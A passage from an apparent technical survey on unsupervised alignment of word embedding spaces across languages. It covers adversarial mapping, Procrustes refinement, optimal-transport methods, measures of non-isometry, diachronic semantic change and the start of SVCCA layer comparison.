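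In the earlier invented example with the date "11/09/2002", CSLS pairs "cat" with *gatto*, "dog" with *cane* and "horse" with *cavallo* in both directions. The date also has a best English match, but that English word's best match is its own translation, so the date is left out of the dictionary. Keeping only pairs that match in both directions makes the dictionary much smaller but more accurate.

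One can repeat the two steps, since a better rotation gives a better dictionary. Conneau and colleagues usually gained less than one point from further rounds. But the first round helps only if it uses enough words. In Cole's French–English test, refining on the 1,000 most frequent source words gave a P@1 of 75.3%, slightly below the 76.2% of his unrefined map. Using 10,000 words gave 84.2%, and 50,000 gave 84.3%.

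#### Choosing a model without translations

Adversarial training can produce a worse mapping if it continues too long, and its results depend on settings such as the learning rate. Researchers usually choose settings by testing them on known translations, which an unsupervised method does not have. Conneau and colleagues instead translated the 10,000 most frequent source words with CSLS and computed the average cosine similarity between each mapped word and its predicted translation. They used this average to decide when to stop training, when to lower the learning rate and which settings to keep.

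The average cosine tracked translation accuracy more closely than the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one cloud must move to become the other. It also did better than the rule of Zhang and co-workers, who looked for sudden drops in the discriminator's accuracy. *Unsupervised Word Translation Pairing using Refinement based Point Set Registration* (2020) extended the criterion to 25,000 words and found that computing it in both translation directions matched accuracy better than using one. The criterion can rank several maps, but a high average cosine does not prove that the pairs are translations.

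### Accuracy at each stage

Conneau and colleagues reported P@1 after each stage, using 1,500 test words and 200,000 candidate translations. The last row gives P@1 for a rotation fitted to a dictionary of 5,000 source words.

| Stage | English–Spanish | English–Russian | English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial map, nearest neighbour | 69.8 | 29.1 | 18.5 |
| Adversarial map, CSLS | 75.7 | 37.2 | 23.4 |
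| After refinement, nearest neighbour | 79.1 | 37.3 | 30.9 |
| After refinement, CSLS | 81.7 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| Supervised rotation, CSLS | 81.4 | 51.7 | 42.7 |

For English–Spanish, the method without a dictionary beat the one with a dictionary by 0.3 points, or four or five test words. Conneau and colleagues suggested that the supervised map was limited by its fixed dictionary, while refinement could use more anchors. If so, the same refinement should also improve the supervised map. Hoshen and Wolf (2018), in *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation*, tried this and raised its score to 82.4%, so the dictionary keeps a small advantage when both methods have the same final step.

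The dictionary helped much more with the other two pairs, where the unsupervised method trailed by 7.7 and 10.2 points. Still, the unsupervised method translated about a third of the Chinese test words correctly with no shared alphabet or known word pairs. Methods that start from identical strings, like the one Smith and colleagues tried, have few to use for Chinese. The next section covers the failures on more distant languages.

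A single score also doesn't show how often training failed. Artetxe and colleagues ran Conneau and colleagues' published code ten times on the English–Italian benchmark, whose vectors come from general web text. The best run had a P@1 of 45.4%, close to the reported 45.1%, but only three of the ten runs exceeded 5%. On the easier Spanish–English data of Zhang and colleagues, all ten runs succeeded, and their average P@1 was within half a percentage point of the best.

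### Why matching means and covariances was not enough

A simpler approach is to match summary statistics of the two clouds. As a baseline, Conneau and colleagues looked for a map that gave both the same mean and the same covariance matrix, which describes the variance in each direction and the correlations between directions. This amounts to rotating the *principal components* of one language, its directions of greatest variance, onto those of the other. They reported that this baseline did not work.

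Each principal component can be matched in two ways because its sign is arbitrary. With 300 components, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs, all with the same covariance. Conneau and colleagues resolved the signs with an existing graph-matching method, but small differences between the corpora can still swap or mix components with nearly equal variance.

The equilateral triangle is an extreme case, because its variance is the same in every direction. Any rotation about its centre leaves the mean and covariance unchanged, even if the corners don't line up. A discriminator could reject a rotation that misaligns the corners, since it can learn where they are. Conneau and colleagues explained more generally that adversarial training can match all moments of the distribution and focus on particular regions, while the baseline matches only the first two moments.

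### Iterative closest point

Hoshen and Wolf showed that covariances can still provide a useful starting point. They centred the vectors of the 5,000 most frequent words in each language and projected each set onto its own 50 leading principal components. They then applied a version of *iterative closest point*, a method for aligning three-dimensional scans that matches each point to its nearest neighbour in the other set, fits a map to the matches, and repeats.

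They learned one map for each direction of translation, starting from the identity. The loss penalised the distance between matched words and the difference between each word's vector and the result of passing it through both maps. For linear maps, the second penalty is related to orthogonality, though it strictly requires only that the second map undo the first. The matches found in 50 dimensions then initialised the same procedure on the full 300-dimensional vectors. The second half of that stage used only mutual nearest neighbours as matches.

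The starting point was usually bad, so Hoshen and Wolf ran the first stage 500 times. The runs differed in the order of the training data and in the random numbers used by the fast algorithm for principal components. Only 16.8% of the runs succeeded for English–Spanish and 1.2% for English–Arabic. Hoshen and Wolf kept the run with the smallest total distance between matched words, a measure that needs no translations. Successful runs were easy to recognise because their distances formed a separate, clearly lower peak. One run took 47 seconds on a CPU.

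The method assumes that the two languages share their main directions of variation in roughly the same order. In English–Spanish tests, P@1 was 82.2% with the 50 leading components, but even the best of 500 runs scored 0% with all 300 components or with no projection onto components. The weaker components apparently do not correspond well enough between the languages to give the method a usable starting point.

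Replacing the gradient steps with an exact Procrustes fit on all matches made the search less reliable. That version failed in all 500 runs for English–Italian and English–Arabic. An exact fit to mostly wrong matches can preserve the errors, while updates on small random batches can still move away from them.

### Self-learning from similarity distributions

Artetxe and colleagues found their first matches by comparing each word's similarities to the other words of its own language. They began with the table XXᵀ, which holds the cosines between all pairs of words when the vectors have unit length. Rotating the vectors does not change this table. If the two spaces are isometric, the Italian table has the same entries with its rows and columns reordered. Sorting the numbers within each row removes the differences in column order, so a word and its translation have identical sorted rows.

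Suppose the cosine between "dog" and "cat" is 0.7, between "dog" and "two" 0.2, and between "cat" and "two" 0.1. Each word's sorted similarities to the other two are then (0.7, 0.2) for "dog", (0.7, 0.1) for "cat" and (0.2, 0.1) for "two". An Italian word with the sorted similarities (0.2, 0.1) must be *due*, whatever the order of the Italian vocabulary. But the lists for "dog" and "cat" are so close that a small error would swap their translations.

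Such confusions are typical when there are thousands of words and the isometry is only approximate. Artetxe and colleagues applied the idea to the 4,000 most frequent words, using the square root of each table, which worked better in practice. Only 0.52% of the resulting English–Italian translations were correct. The map fitted to them was still better than chance, with an average cosine of 0.112 between true translation pairs, compared with 0.009 for a random map and 0.582 for the best supervised one.

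*Self-learning* then improves the map by repeating the two steps of Procrustes refinement, fitting a rotation and rebuilding the dictionary, until progress stops.

An earlier version from 2017 started from 25 known word pairs and reached 37.3% on English–Italian, close to the 39.7% it reached with 5,000 pairs. The procedure tends to get stuck when it starts from a much weaker dictionary. To prevent this, Artetxe and colleagues built the dictionary in both directions, restricted it to the 20,000 most frequent words, and used CSLS to find the translations. They also set random entries of the similarity matrix to zero, keeping 10% at first and doubling that share each time progress stopped. The randomness lets the dictionary vary from round to round, so early mistakes do not become permanent.

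On English–Italian, all ten runs succeeded, with an average P@1 of 48.1%. Replacing the first dictionary with a random one gave 0.02%, and replacing CSLS with plain nearest neighbours gave 0%, because hubs filled the dictionary. The random zeroing mattered only for English–Finnish. The system's last step gives more weight to the directions in which the two languages agree best, so the final map is no longer a pure rotation. Without that step the average was 45.6%, about the same as the 45.3% of the best supervised system in the comparison.

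### Two methods based on optimal transport

Optimal transport finds the way of moving one set of points onto another that minimizes the total cost, given a cost for each pair of points. Ordinary optimal transport cannot match the words of two languages directly, because the cost of moving an English vector to an Italian one depends on the arbitrary rotation between the two spaces. Two approaches from 2018 handle this rotation in different ways.

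#### Wasserstein Procrustes

Grave and colleagues minimised ‖XQ − PY‖² over Q and P directly, an approach they called Procrustes in Wasserstein distance. Solving for the full permutation takes too long, so at each step they drew a few hundred words at random from each language. They found the best matching P between the two samples under the current rotation Q, then changed Q by a gradient step of −αG, where α is the step size and

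G = −2XᵀPY

with X and Y now containing only the sampled words. The result is no longer orthogonal, so they reset its singular values to 1.

Since the two samples are independent, the translation of a sampled English word is often missing from the Italian sample, and the method matches the word to another word nearby. It relies on these errors averaging out. Larger samples reduce the errors but take longer. English–Spanish P@1 by nearest neighbour was 68.5% with samples of 100 words, which took under two minutes, and 76.3% with samples of 1,600 words, which took 22 minutes.

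The starting rotation comes from the tables of inner products K_X = XXᵀ and K_Y = YYᵀ for the 2,500 most frequent words. If the spaces are isometric, the right permutation satisfies K_X P = P K_Y. Finding the permutation that comes closest to satisfying this equation is too hard in general, so Grave and colleagues allowed P to have fractional entries, with every row and column adding up to 1. This makes the problem convex, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. A Procrustes fit to this soft matching then gives the rotation.

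They tested this starting point by aligning English vectors with other English vectors, where the correct matches are known. The two sets differed in random seed, training text, context window or training algorithm. Accuracy on less frequent words was 70%, 62%, 39% and 59% in these four cases from random starts, and between 98.5% and 100% from the convex start. In the last case, the soft matching alone identified none of these words, but it was still a good enough starting point.

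The method assumes that words correspond one to one and that the spaces differ by a rotation. Grave and colleagues acknowledge that real vocabularies violate the first assumption. A word may have several translations, or none, among the frequent words of the other language.

#### Gromov–Wasserstein matching

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, avoided the rotation altogether. Let C be the table of similarities between English words and C′ the corresponding Italian table. They looked for a matrix Γ of non-negative weights, where Γᵢⱼ measures how strongly English word i is matched to Italian word j, that minimises

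½ Σ (Cᵢₖ − C′ⱼₗ)² Γᵢⱼ Γₖₗ

where the sum runs over all i, j, k and l. A match of i to j and k to l costs little if the similarity between the two English words is close to that between the two Italian words. All words receive equal total weight, so a single hub cannot absorb many translations. The entries of Γ can serve as translations directly, without a nearest-neighbour search.

For exact permutations, this method compares the same two tables as the starting step of Grave and colleagues, but its fractional version is not convex and serves as the main objective. The algorithm solves a series of ordinary transport problems, each made easier by a term that favours spread-out matches. The objective fell steadily during training and closely followed translation accuracy, so it could also guide model selection. Memory limited the problem to 20,000 words per language, and a single Procrustes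 fit to the soft matches extended the alignment to the remaining words.

The method does not assume that a linear map connects the two spaces, and the spaces can have different numbers of dimensions. However, their similarities must be on a comparable scale. On the English–Italian benchmark, the two similarity tables had different ranges, and rescaling them to a common range raised P@1 from 44.4% to 49.2%. For English–Spanish on the same kind of data, rescaling raised it from 12.5% to 37.6%.

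### How much of the score comes from refinement

The table compares the P@1 of these methods on the fastText Wikipedia vectors, all with CSLS. "Before" and "after" refer to the final Procrustes refinement. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used only one Procrustes fit.

| Method | English–Spanish, before | English–Spanish, after | English–Russian, before | English–Russian, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 75.7 | 81.7 | 37.2 | 44.0 |
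| Iterative closest point | 81.1 | 82.1 | 44.4 | 47.5 |
| Wasserstein Procrustes | 79.8 | 82.8 | 37.5 | 43.7 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | 81.7 | – | 45.1 | – |
| Supervised rotation | 81.4 | 82.4 | 51.7 | 50.7 |

Small differences between rows mean little, partly because Grave and colleagues centred and normalised the vectors, while the adversarial results use unmodified vectors. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also list 52.4% for the adversarial method on English–Russian, compared with 44.0% in the original paper, so their comparison for that pair is uncertain.

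For English–Spanish, refinement narrowed the spread between methods' scores from 5.4 points to 1.1. Across ten translation directions between English and other European languages, it raised the adversarial method's P@1 by 4 to 13 points. It added at most 6 points to iterative closest point, which already ends by refitting its map to mutual nearest neighbours. Refinement helped more when Conneau and colleagues looked up Italian translations of whole English sentences, where it raised P@1 from 42.5% to 65.9%. Supervision gave 66.1%.

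The adversarial step thus accounts for most of the gain in P@1, raising it from nearly zero to about 70%, but a much weaker start can lead to a similar final score. Self-learning began with a dictionary that was 0.52% correct, and it reached 82.3% on English–Spanish in the tests in *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2020), compared with 83.2% for the adversarial system. A high final score is therefore weak evidence that the first step aligned the spaces well.

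The starting point still matters for harder pairs. For English–Russian, the unsupervised methods remained 3 to 7 points below the supervised map after the same refinement, so refinement led to different solutions from different starts. Li and colleagues tested this dependence by randomly replacing entries in the initial dictionary before running self-learning. They measured dictionary quality as the average cosine between the chosen and correct translations, which counts near misses as partly correct. Self-learning succeeded only when this quality exceeded a threshold, which varied by language pair. For English–Chinese, the method's own initial dictionary fell below the threshold, and the final P@1 was 0.07%. Starting from 150 known word pairs instead raised it to 37.1%.

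## Languages and corpora whose vector spaces do not match, 2016–2020

Most early tests of alignment without a dictionary paired English with languages that have large Wikipedias, and used the same algorithm and settings for both sets of vectors. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, changed these conditions one at a time. They ran the adversarial system of Conneau and colleagues, with its Procrustes refinement, on six more languages, all more inflected than English (Finnish, for example, has more than ten grammatical cases). For comparison, they kept the refinement but replaced the adversarial step with a dictionary of identically spelled words, like the one Smith and colleagues had used. The table gives P@1 with CSLS, in per cent. The last column shows a measure of how much the two spaces differ, which the next subsection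 explains.

| Language pair | Adversarial | Identical spellings | Spectral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.89 | 82.62 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.83 | 52.63 | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.71 | 39.22 | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.06 | 46.56 | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.62 | 24.35 | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.07 | 42.96 | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.00 | 31.45 | 6.61 |
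| English–Finnish | 0.09 | 28.01 | 7.33 |

The adversarial method failed almost completely for Greek, Estonian and Finnish, although starting from identically spelled words produced a usable map for all three. With other random seeds, about one run in ten on these languages did as well as on Turkish. Cutting the vectors from 300 dimensions to 40 raised the scores for Finnish to 15.33% and Greek to 24.17%, but lowered the score for Spanish to 50.33%. Søgaard and colleagues suspected that the longer vectors overfit rare peculiarities of each language.

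"On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction" (2018) reports a P@1 of zero for unsupervised English–Finnish alignment. The Finnish vectors were trained on only 12 million words, compared with 363 million for Spanish, but P@1 was still zero with new Finnish vectors trained on a web corpus of 1.7 billion words. The paper concludes that the amount of text could not explain the failure. However, the new corpus also changed the kind of text, which had a large effect in another of the paper's experiments. That experiment used vectors trained on parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents, with 1.1 million sentences each. English–Spanish alignment worked whenever the text in both languages came from the same domain, and fell to nearly zero when the domains differed. Even within Wikipedia, the smaller corpora lowered the English–Spanish score to 46.52%.

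### Measuring the distance from isometry

Søgaard and colleagues also compared the shapes of the spaces without fitting a map. They took a small set of words, drew an edge from each word to its nearest neighbour in the set, and did the same for the translations. Two such graphs are *isomorphic* if relabelling the words of one gives exactly the edges of the other, and they must be isomorphic if the spaces are isometric. Of ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, only one gave isomorphic graphs.

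This test is strict, because a tiny change in distance can move an edge. If "dog" has a cosine of 0.70 with "cat" and 0.69 with "horse" in English, and the two values trade places in Spanish, the graph changes although the geometry is almost the same. English–Spanish was also the pair with the highest translation score, so a rotation can work well between spaces that fail the test.

A graded measure is therefore more useful. Let A be the matrix with a 1 wherever an edge joins two words, and D the diagonal matrix that holds each word's number of edges. The matrix L = D − A is the graph's *Laplacian*, and its eigenvalues do not depend on how one numbers the words. For each graph, Søgaard and colleagues found the smallest k for which the k largest eigenvalues make up more than 90% of the total. They took the smaller k of the two and computed

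Δ = Σᵢ (λ₁ᵢ − λ₂ᵢ)²

over the k largest eigenvalues of each graph. For example, if "dog" has edges to "cat" and "horse" but those two have no edge between them, the eigenvalues are 3, 1 and 0. If all three Spanish words have edges to each other, the eigenvalues are 3, 3 and 0. Here k is 2 and Δ = 0² + 2² = 4. Isomorphic graphs always have Δ = 0, but some graphs with different shapes also share all their eigenvalues.

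Across the eight language pairs in the table, the correlation between Δ and the adversarial method's P@1 was about 0.89. Patra and colleagues repeated the comparison on other pairs and found a weaker correlation of 0.61. They proposed a measure based on the *Gromov–Hausdorff distance*. The Hausdorff distance between two point clouds is the largest gap between any point and its nearest neighbour in the other cloud. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is the smallest Hausdorff distance over all ways of laying one cloud on the other without distortion.

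That minimum is too hard to compute, so Patra and colleagues used a lower bound. They connected all points closer than some threshold t, raised t, and recorded the values at which separate clusters merged. A rotation changes none of these values, so if two languages' lists differ, their spaces are not isometric. Spaces that are not isometric can still have the same list. For example, the points of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 merge at 3 and 4, as do those of a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 6.

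Patra and colleagues computed the distance from the 5,000 most frequent words of each language. It was 0.17 for English–French, 0.20 for English–Spanish, 0.44 for English–Russian, 0.50 for English–Hindi and 0.92 for English–Korean. These distances correlated at 0.87 with the errors of the adversarial method. They attributed the differences to how distantly the languages are related, but Swedish, a Germanic language like English, was farther from English (0.46) than Russian was. A possible reason is that a bot wrote most of the articles in the Swedish Wikipedia, a fact that Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard mention in a discussion of skewed corpora in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020).

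### Two sets of English vectors

Aligning English with English removes language differences and is the case closest to comparing two neural networks trained on the same task. In an appendix to their 2017 paper, Conneau and colleagues aligned pairs of English spaces that differed in random seed, algorithm or corpus. Vectors that differed only in seed aligned perfectly. Vectors from different algorithms, such as skip-gram and CBOW, also aligned well when matched using CSLS. Vectors from Wikipedia and from Gigaword, a collection of news text, aligned less well, especially for rarer words, and alignment was worse still when both the algorithm and the corpus differed. They again attributed this to differing co-occurrence patterns.

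Søgaard and colleagues found that the choice of algorithm had a much larger effect between languages. With skip-gram on both sides, English–Spanish P@1 stayed above 80% when they changed the Spanish context window, the lengths of fastText's letter sequences, or both. Replacing skip-gram with CBOW for Spanish alone reduced P@1 to between 0.00% and 0.13%. The Spanish CBOW vectors matched human ratings of word similarity about as well as the skip-gram vectors did, so they were not of poor quality.

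*Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* (Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard, 2018) studied alignment within a single language. They trained five embedding algorithms on two non-overlapping samples, each a tenth of the English Wikipedia, and measured how often a word's nearest neighbour after alignment was the same word.

| Method | Same algorithm, different samples | Different algorithms |
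|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, with Procrustes refinement | 99.2–99.7% | 0.0% for all ten pairs |
| Procrustes with 5,000 known pairs | – | 96.7–99.9% |

Every pair of algorithms therefore has an orthogonal map that matches nearly all the words, but the adversarial method never found it. Centring or normalising the vectors did not help. During the failed runs, the discriminator's loss dropped quickly and the map could not recover. Hartmann and colleagues suggested that the algorithms' different biases create many local optima in the loss, but presented this as an open problem. The zeros conflict with the earlier appendix, which reports good alignment across algorithms but does not specify whether that fit used known pairs.

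These results limit what one can infer from an alignment score. A score of zero from the adversarial method shows that its search failed, but not whether the spaces match. A score near 100% from the supervised method shows that nearly every word's nearest neighbour is correct, which can be true even if many distances have changed.

Vulić and colleagues instead varied the amount of training, aligning fully trained English vectors with English vectors trained on less text. Frequent words reached a perfect score only when the second corpus had a million sentences. Infrequent words needed five million, more than most small-language Wikipedias contain. Stopping training early had a similar effect. Undertrained English vectors are then as hard to match as those of a foreign language, even though the grammar and vocabulary are the same.

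### Typology, training data or separate training

The English experiments made it less likely that language differences alone caused the failures. To measure how much of the problem came from training data, Vulić and colleagues simulated smaller languages by cutting the Spanish Wikipedia to between 10,000 and 15 million sentences. They trained vectors on each version and mapped them to English with a supervised rotation. Translation improved with more text, levelling off at one to two million sentences for frequent words and at about ten million for rarer ones. Experiments with Arabic and Japanese followed the same pattern.

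To compare Spanish with languages from the same regions, they sampled articles so that both Wikipedias were similar in size and topics, then reduced every word to its dictionary form. The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, where a correct translation counts 1 in first place, ½ in second, ⅓ in third, and so on.

| Training text | English–Spanish | English–Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
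| Random samples of equal size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Samples matched by topic | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| Matched samples without inflection | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

Vulić and colleagues attributed most of the variation between language pairs to training conditions, which the Basque results only partly support. Matching the corpora for size and topic closed about a sixth of the gap between Basque and Spanish. Most of the remaining reduction came from removing inflections, which lowered the Spanish score by 0.130 and the Basque score by 0.016, so the gap narrowed because Spanish got worse. The gap between Quechua and Spanish disappeared, but on a corpus of 409,000 words both languages scored below 0.1, too low for a tie to be informative. Galician gives the clearest match, scoring 0.671 against 0.669 for Spanish on matched samples, but the two languages are closely related, so an explanation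 based on language differences would also predict a small gap.

Vulić and colleagues also found that the spaces kept becoming more alike after translation scores had stopped improving. They measured this with *relational similarity*, which sorts the cosines between words within each language and computes the correlation between the two sorted lists. Sorting makes any two lists rise together, so even unrelated spaces get a positive value, and only changes in the score for a given language pair are informative.

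In *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2019) examined whether training each language separately causes the mismatch between vector spaces. They compared two methods on parallel corpora, in which each sentence has a translation, so that both languages covered the same content. One method trained skip-gram vectors separately and aligned them by unsupervised self-learning. The other, *joint learning*, trained both languages at once, with each word predicting the contexts of its translation as well as its own.

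| Languages | P@1, joint | P@1, mapped | Δ, joint | Δ, mapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish–English | 65.2 | 26.3 | 28.9 | 115.9 |
| Spanish–English | 68.7 | 65.4 | 31.2 | 47.8 |
| German–English | 70.6 | 65.3 | 32.8 | 39.4 |
| Italian–English | 71.5 | 64.1 | 26.5 | 43.9 |

These P@1 scores use plain nearest neighbours, and Δ is the Laplacian measure, here computed on the 10,000 most frequent words. Joint learning brought Finnish close to the other languages, so Finnish grammar does not prevent a shared space. Joint learning also produced less hubness than mapping. With 200,000 English candidates, it took about 900 words to cover the nearest neighbours of a tenth of the Finnish vocabulary after joint learning, compared with about 240 after mapping.

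The comparison does not isolate separate training as the cause, because joint learning uses word-by-word alignments of millions of sentences while the mapping method uses no translations. Ormazabal and colleagues acknowledge that the two approaches need different amounts of supervision. Finnish also had the smallest corpus, with 55 million words on the English side compared with 503 million for German. At about that size, Vulić and colleagues still saw gains for less frequent words. The two findings are consistent if separate training produces vector spaces with matching shapes only when each language has enough text, and joint training compensates for a shortage by linking the languages. Neither experiment tests this directly.

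### Relaxing the rotation

One way to align spaces that are not isometric is to let the map do more than rotate. Patra and colleagues trained a linear map W on the sum of three losses: the adversarial loss, a loss that falls as known translations become more similar, and a loss that keeps xWWᵀ close to x. The third is a soft orthogonality constraint, so W can stretch some directions if that reduces the other two losses.

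Known translation pairs help because matching whole clouds of word vectors can miss detail. In an artificial example with two large clusters that contained smaller ones, the unsupervised method aligned the large clusters every time but placed the smaller ones correctly in only half the runs. The same pattern appeared in real translations, where "aunt" became the Russian for "grandmother" and "Uruguay" became "Argentina".

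With only 50 known pairs, the combined method reached 82.1% for English–Spanish and 32.6% for English–Chinese, whereas the free map of Joulin and colleagues, trained on a loss built from CSLS, scored about zero on both. Most of this gain comes from using the unpaired words. With the full dictionary, the evidence for relaxing the rotation is mixed. Using a cosine loss on the known pairs, the relaxed map did better than a strict rotation for English–Russian (55.7% against 51.7%) but worse for English–Chinese (41.1% against 42.7%). The CSLS loss alone reached 45.9% for Chinese, and adding the relaxed constraint raised this to 48.7%.

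Another option is to use several maps. *Multi-Adversarial Learning for Cross-Lingual Word Embeddings* (2020) measured the P@1 of a single adversarial map in different parts of the English space, for French and for Chinese. Accuracy was uneven, and the proposed system learns a different linear map for each part. *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (Peng, Stevenson and colleagues, 2020) gives a condition under which one linear map is enough. It proves that the true map between two languages is linear if and only if it preserves the analogies within each. An analogy such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" forms a parallelogram, and a linear map sends parallelograms to parallelograms. But linearity is weaker than isometry, so preserved analogies do not imply that a rotation would fit.

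### What the test dictionaries reward

Differences of one or two points depend on the test words. Vulić and colleagues cite earlier studies which found that the standard dictionaries contain too many names and over-emphasise frequent words. The vectors of frequent words converge with much less text, so a test dominated by them can hide poor alignment in the rest of the vocabulary. Vulić and colleagues made an English–Spanish test set of 900 word pairs, without names and divided evenly among three frequency ranges. A native Spanish speaker checked the translations.

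Scores also vary by word type. In the English–Spanish tests of Søgaard and colleagues, P@1 was 85.53% for adjectives and 66.05% for verbs. Words with an identically spelled translation scored lower (45.94%) than words with a different spelling (62.42%), perhaps because they include many names and loan words. All three groups in the spelling breakdown scored well below the overall 81.89%, so the breakdown must use other query words, and only the order of its groups is informative.

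When Patra and colleagues examined their model's mistakes, they found that many were not real errors, because the predicted word was a synonym of the listed translation or a translation of another sense of the source word. Other predictions were antonyms, which occur in similar contexts and so have similar vectors.

### Reading the misfit as a change of meaning

Historical linguists use the same rotation for the opposite purpose. They train vectors separately on text from different decades, pair each word with itself, and align one decade with another. A translator hopes for a small mismatch, but here the mismatch is the result. If x is a word's vector in one decade and y its vector in another, the word's change is

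change = 1 − cos(xQ, y)

where Q is the Procrustes rotation fitted to the shared vocabulary. The mismatch that remains may reflect a change in how people used the word.

In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton and colleagues (2016) proposed two laws from such measurements: frequent words change more slowly (the *law of conformity*), and words with many senses change faster (the *law of innovation*). Hamilton and colleagues recommended that later studies use the effect of frequency as a baseline when testing for other causes of change.

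But frequency also affects the measurement, because vectors of rare words come from few examples and contain more noise. Suppose a word's meaning stays the same and its true vector has length 1, but each decade adds random noise of squared length 100/n, where n is the number of occurrences. If the noise is perpendicular to the true vector and unrelated between decades, the expected cosine between two decades' vectors is 1/(1 + 100/n). The apparent change, measured as one minus the cosine, is about 0.17 for a word with 500 occurrences and 0.002 for one with 50,000. For large n it is approximately proportional to 1/n. Noise alone can therefore produce a law of conformity, in which frequent words appear to change more slowly, as it does in this invented example.

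In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman (2017) tested proposed laws of semantic change against shuffled corpora, which mix texts from all periods so that the parts cannot differ in date. They argued that a law holds only if its effect appears in the real corpus and disappears or weakens in a matched control. Much of the reported pattern survived the shuffling, so that part was an artefact of the vectors. They also concluded that word frequency cannot be evaluated as an independent factor with the representations they analysed.

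*Words are Malleable* (2017) compared speeches by Labour and Conservative members of the British parliament during the Thatcher years and found the law of conformity there too, though not clearly the law of innovation. The paper interprets this as a sign that the law extends to political differences. However, the two sets of speeches come from the same period, and frequency-dependent noise would produce the same result. A survey, *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), described the existence of such laws as an open question. *Word Embeddings* (2020) again compared a historical corpus with a randomly composed one, using words that occur at least 500 times in each period, and found that vectors also vary between random samples.

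Researchers still use the method without such a control. In *Dynamics of Meaning*, Jayatilleke and de Silva (2026) aligned Sinhala vectors from six centuries between the 13th and the 20th, using 210 anchor words and a dated corpus of 64,813 words in total. The squared residual averaged 174 for vectors trained separately on each century and 58 for vectors initialized from one model of modern Sinhala. For 210 unit vectors, these correspond to average cosines of about 0.59 and 0.86. The better fit may come largely from the shared starting point, a possibility they raise. The study also uses fewer anchors than the vectors' 300 dimensions, and with so few anchors a rotation can fit even unrelated vectors fairly well.

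They marked a word as changed if its similarity was more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average. In any normal distribution, 21% of values fall below that threshold, and their six combinations of vectors and alignment methods marked 16% to 22% of words. Shuffled text would probably give a similar share, but the paper's main text reports no such test. The number of marked words is therefore not evidence of change, and the argument depends on reading individual examples.

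### Word translation in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, large language models can translate words without a rotation between separate vector spaces, because they learn many languages in one network. The aligned vectors of the 2010s are now mainly useful where text is scarce or where researchers are studying the geometry itself. In *Edeflip*, Abioye and Ge (2025) describe alignment as the state of the art in machine translation, which is out of date, but their experiment is a useful test of the supervised method on Yoruba, a West African language with over 50 million speakers and few digital resources.

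A Procrustes rotation was fitted to 3,693 English–Yoruba pairs and tested on 161 others. With Yoruba vectors from Wikipedia, whose text often lacks the accents that distinguish letters and tones, P@1 was 12.42% after centring and normalisation. With vectors from carefully selected news and web text, it was 19.38%, or about 31 words. Without centring and normalisation, the vectors from the selected text scored lower than those from Wikipedia, 6.88% against 10.56%, though on such a small test set that gap is only about six words. All four scores are far below the 77.4% that the same method reached for English–Spanish.

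Language models also need enough text in a language. When Jayatilleke and de Silva added Sinhala words to the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, and continued its training on their historical corpus, its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, rose from 2.86 to 624. Continued training with the original vocabulary lowered perplexity to 2.18.

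## Procrustes as a distance between hidden layers, 2017–2025

Researchers who compare neural networks fit a rotation as in word translation, but keep only the size of the residual as a measure of how much two layers differ. This measure adds up the mismatch over all inputs, whereas historical linguists had measured it word by word.

Pairing is easy here because both networks can receive the same inputs. The rows of X and Y now correspond to the same n images or sentences, the columns correspond to the units of one layer in each network, and both matrices are centred. Unlike translations, which can be checked against a dictionary, distances between hidden layers have no known correct values. The choice of a score therefore depends on which differences between layers ought to count.

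### Ignoring every linear change of coordinates

One approach ignores any invertible linear change of coordinates. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes a unit by the vector of its n responses and a layer by the subspace that these vectors span. It compares two such subspaces with *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), which finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. CCA then finds another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until the smaller layer has no directions left.

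One can compute all the correlations at once. Define

Q_X = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2) and Q_Y = Y(YᵀY)^(−1/2)

This operation, called whitening, makes the columns uncorrelated and gives them equal length. The canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ … are the singular values of Q_XᵀQ_Y, and the usual score is their average over the p directions of the smaller layer:

mean CCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_p) / p

Multiplying X by an invertible matrix changes Q_X only by a rotation, which does not affect the singular values. The argument for ignoring such a change is the same as for the film recommender, since a matching change in the next layer's weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

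Whitening also gives a direction with almost no variance the same weight as the strongest one. Raghu and colleagues considered many of the weak directions to be mostly noise, so their method, *singular vector CCA* (SVCCA), applies CCA only to the leading directions that together explain 99% of the variance in each layer. SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map only if the map does not change which directions are kept.

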